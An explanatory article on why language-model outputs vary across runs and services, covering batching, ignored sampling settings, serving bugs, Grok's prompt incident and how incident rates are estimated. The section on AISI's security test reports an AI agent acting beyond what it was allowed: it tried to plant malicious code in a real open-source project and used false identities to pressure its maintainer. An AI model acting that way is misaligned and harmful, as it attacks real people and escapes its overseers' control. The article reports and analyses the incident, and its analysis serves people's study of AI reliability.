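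In mixture-of-experts models, blocks contain many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If two experts score almost the same, a rounding difference can change which one processes the token. In some designs, each expert also accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, so other people's requests can push a token to a different expert. The cause is again how the server groups requests and adds numbers, but switching experts can change a logit by much more than its last digit.

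### Settings that have no effect

Many current models no longer allow the usual method for getting repeatable replies, which is to set the temperature to zero and fix the seed. Google's documentation page *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that the model ignores any custom value for temperature, top-k or top-p, and Google asks programmers in its developer guide to remove these settings from their requests. Suzuki (2026) tried temperature zero on seven commercial models in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*. Two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family rejected the setting, and the two Gemini models accepted it but did not use it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, an older model, ran at temperature zero.

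A system that ignores a setting can cause more trouble than one that rejects it, because a researcher may report "temperature 0" in a paper without knowing that the setting had no effect.

A model's output may vary even when the seed is fixed. LangChain, which makes software for building applications on language models, describes Google's seed setting as a "best effort" and says identical output isn't guaranteed. According to *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026), the seed options from OpenAI and other providers make repetition likely but not certain.

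### The same request to fourteen services

Suzuki measured how much these services vary when judging whether public documents about blood glucose meters meet a requirement. Each reply contained a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a reason and quoted evidence. Suzuki tested seven models, each through two routes, such as Anthropic's own interface and Amazon's Bedrock service, for 14 services in all. Each service received 70 prompts, five times a day on two consecutive days.

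None of the 14 systems gave the same output every time, and 12 changed at least one label. For example, one requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 labeled this requirement "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

The table shows how many of the 70 prompts produced any difference between the five runs on a single day. The last row is for an open-weight model run on Suzuki's own server with batch-invariant kernels.

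| Model and route | Label | Cited passages | Any of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft Azure | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The OpenAI and Claude 5.5 models ran at their default sampling settings, so random sampling may explain most of their variation. It doesn't explain the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran at temperature zero. Both routes to that model used the same version name, but its text varied on 31 prompts through one route and 2 through the other. The serving software or the order of arithmetic operations probably causes the difference, though Suzuki could see the services only from outside and doesn't name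 a cause.

With reasoning turned down, the number of prompts with a changed label went up in seven of the eight services that allowed it. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI, the number tripled, from 14 to 42.

Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs within a day, but the label changed on the second day for one or two prompts, depending on the route. A tester who had stopped after one day would have called the labels stable. The chance that two of its full outputs differed was 1 to 9 percent within a day and 18 to 52 percent across days. Something behind the model name seems to have changed overnight, possibly the weights, the software or the chips.

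The cause was much easier to find on the server that Suzuki controlled. When eight senders made requests at once with batch invariance switched on, all 350 outputs matched those from single requests. When batch invariance was switched off and nothing else changed, the text varied on 58 prompts and the label on 5. Moving the whole system to another type of GPU changed 30 of the 650 labels whose prompts had stayed the same.

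Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic assessment system, which is a reason to examine the comparison carefully. The sample is also small. Even if five runs of a prompt give identical results, the chance of a different result on any one run could still be as high as 45 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level, so a zero in the table is weak evidence of stability.

### When the answers become data

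Many researchers now use language models to turn documents into numbers for statistical analysis. Coqueret and colleagues had models classify the sentiment of corporate filings and examined how variation in the classifications affects regressions, which estimate how one quantity changes with another. They conclude that researchers should treat a model's output as a draw from a distribution rather than a fixed measurement.

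A standard result in statistics shows one way this can go wrong. Suppose a model scores how optimistic each company's filing is, and a researcher uses the scores to predict share prices. If the scores contain random noise that has nothing to do with the true values, the estimated slope shrinks on average by the factor

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

With a true variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the estimated slope is 0.8 times its true value. Averaging five runs per filing cuts the noise variance to 0.05 and raises the estimate to about 0.95 times the true value. Averaging doesn't remove errors that the model makes in every run, such as always reading legal boilerplate as pessimistic.

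*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) suggests that researchers report the exact model version, prompt, settings and date of access, and run the task several times. A replication would succeed if its results fell within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average, with similar limits for regression coefficients. This standard is much the same as the distributional reproducibility that Joshi and colleagues favour. It works only while the model is available, and providers retire old versions at a few months' notice.

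Open-weight models avoid that problem, but only if researchers know who is running them. In *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, Higton, Tucker and Barrie classified sentences from British party manifestos through OpenRouter, a service that sends each request to one of several hosting companies. They found that using an open-weight model at temperature zero did not guarantee reproducible results, because different hosts may answer different requests.

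### New software around the same weights

Suzuki had to guess at what happened inside the services. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes from the inside how a model's behaviour changed without retraining. In early August, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. The company eventually found three separate faults in the systems that serve the model.

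On August 5, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of a million tokens. The error affected 0.8 percent of requests at first, but a routine change to traffic distribution raised that to 16 percent in the worst hour of August 31. The system tended to send a user back to the same server, so some people had a long run of bad replies while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

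On August 25, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. Someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply.

The remaining fault was in the fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero because parts of the calculation ran at different precision and ranked different tokens first, so they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which exposed a bug in the approximate method. For certain batch sizes, that method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

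According to Anthropic, the model itself stayed the same. F, the procedure around the weights, changed, and in the last case the effect also depended on the batch. Ordinary rounding differences change the chosen token only when the top two candidates have nearly equal probabilities, but this bug could exclude a token that was far more probable than any other.

Anthropic had the weights, the code and the server records, but still needed about a month to fix the first fault. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of high demand. Customers could not check this, or distinguish the faults from a new set of weights.

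### Old instructions in a new context

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X, changed abruptly in July 2025 because of its context. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the code that prepares Grok's input added outdated instructions, according to the xAI statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The update stayed live for 16 hours. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*.

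xAI looked for the cause with ablations, which means removing parts of the instructions and seeing what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three passages that it blamed. One described Grok as blunt and unafraid to offend politically correct people, and another asked for engaging, humanlike replies. The third read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." That looks like ordinary advice for a social media account. Applied to an extremist post, it asks for an extremist reply.

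In a passage quoted by Wccftech, xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Grok's weights had indeed not changed, but the instructions had this effect only in combination with those weights. Given the same instructions, a model with different training might have matched a joking tone but refused to match a racist one.

While the update was live, outsiders were already discussing another explanation. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported on July 8 that xAI had changed Grok's system prompt so that Grok would assume media viewpoints were biased. Readers of Grok's posts could see the new instruction and the new behaviour and reasonably connect them, but only xAI could test that connection by running the actual system with each line of the prompt removed.

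The following week xAI edited the prompt again, this time to suppress a habit in the newer Grok 4. The model sometimes responded to the question "What do you think?" by looking up Musk's opinions (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). This habit may well have come from training, so fixing a behavior by editing the prompt doesn't prove that the prompt caused it.

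### An incident during a security test

The security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers on July 28 during a test of hacking skills (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The agents had open internet access, and some safety filters were off. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

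Several features of the context may have contributed. Cyber Daily reports that the challenges had no apparent solution, by mistake, and that AISI thinks this pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. The testers also hadn't forbidden the agents from manipulating people. And it wasn't clear whether the model understood that its targets were real. In reasoning quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model judged that the GitHub site was probably "genuinely real", but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test.

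If a mistaken belief was the cause, correcting it should reduce the attacks. A tester could check this by running the scenario many more times with the same model and changing one feature at a time, such as by stating that the developers are real people or giving the challenge a solution. The original runs can't separate these causes, because the faulty set-up and the missing prohibition occurred together. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws wider lessons about how models behave and how people oversee them.

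In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, so newer models don't always behave better.

### Possible, but how often?

AISI described the behaviour in the incident as "possible, sustained, and new", as quoted in Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. One documented case is enough to show that the behaviour is possible, because it proves that the failure rate isn't zero. Clean tests can only put an upper bound on that rate, however many a developer runs.

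Most case reports don't count the occasions when nothing happened, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. AISI's report does include that count, and Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, writes that 10 out of 122 runs were involved, mostly with Mythos 5. That 8 percent rate comes from two broken challenges with safeguards turned off, so it can't be assumed to hold for office tasks.

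Anthropic attempted a much larger count after four other incidents, in which Claude reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be offline. The company searched its transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the same four incidents, or about one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts, and nothing else as severe. But all four happened in evaluations from a single partner, where a configuration error had connected the model to the internet, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in those tests or anywhere else. Incidents that neither the search nor Claude recognized would also be missing from the count.

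Finding the cause of a change in behavior from outside is often harder still. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2023) cites a comparison in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6 percent in March 2023 to 2.4 percent in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. Neither version was much good at the task. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the drop in accuracy reflected a change in the default answer rather than the loss of an ability.

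Statistical tests can at least detect that something has changed. In 2024, Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared samples from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with samples from Meta's released weights. Eleven had a detectably different distribution of outputs. The test doesn't identify the reason, which could be compressed weights, an extra hidden instruction, a different sampling cut-off or a bug. A closed model has no published weights, so outsiders can only compare its current replies with earlier ones, if someone saved them.
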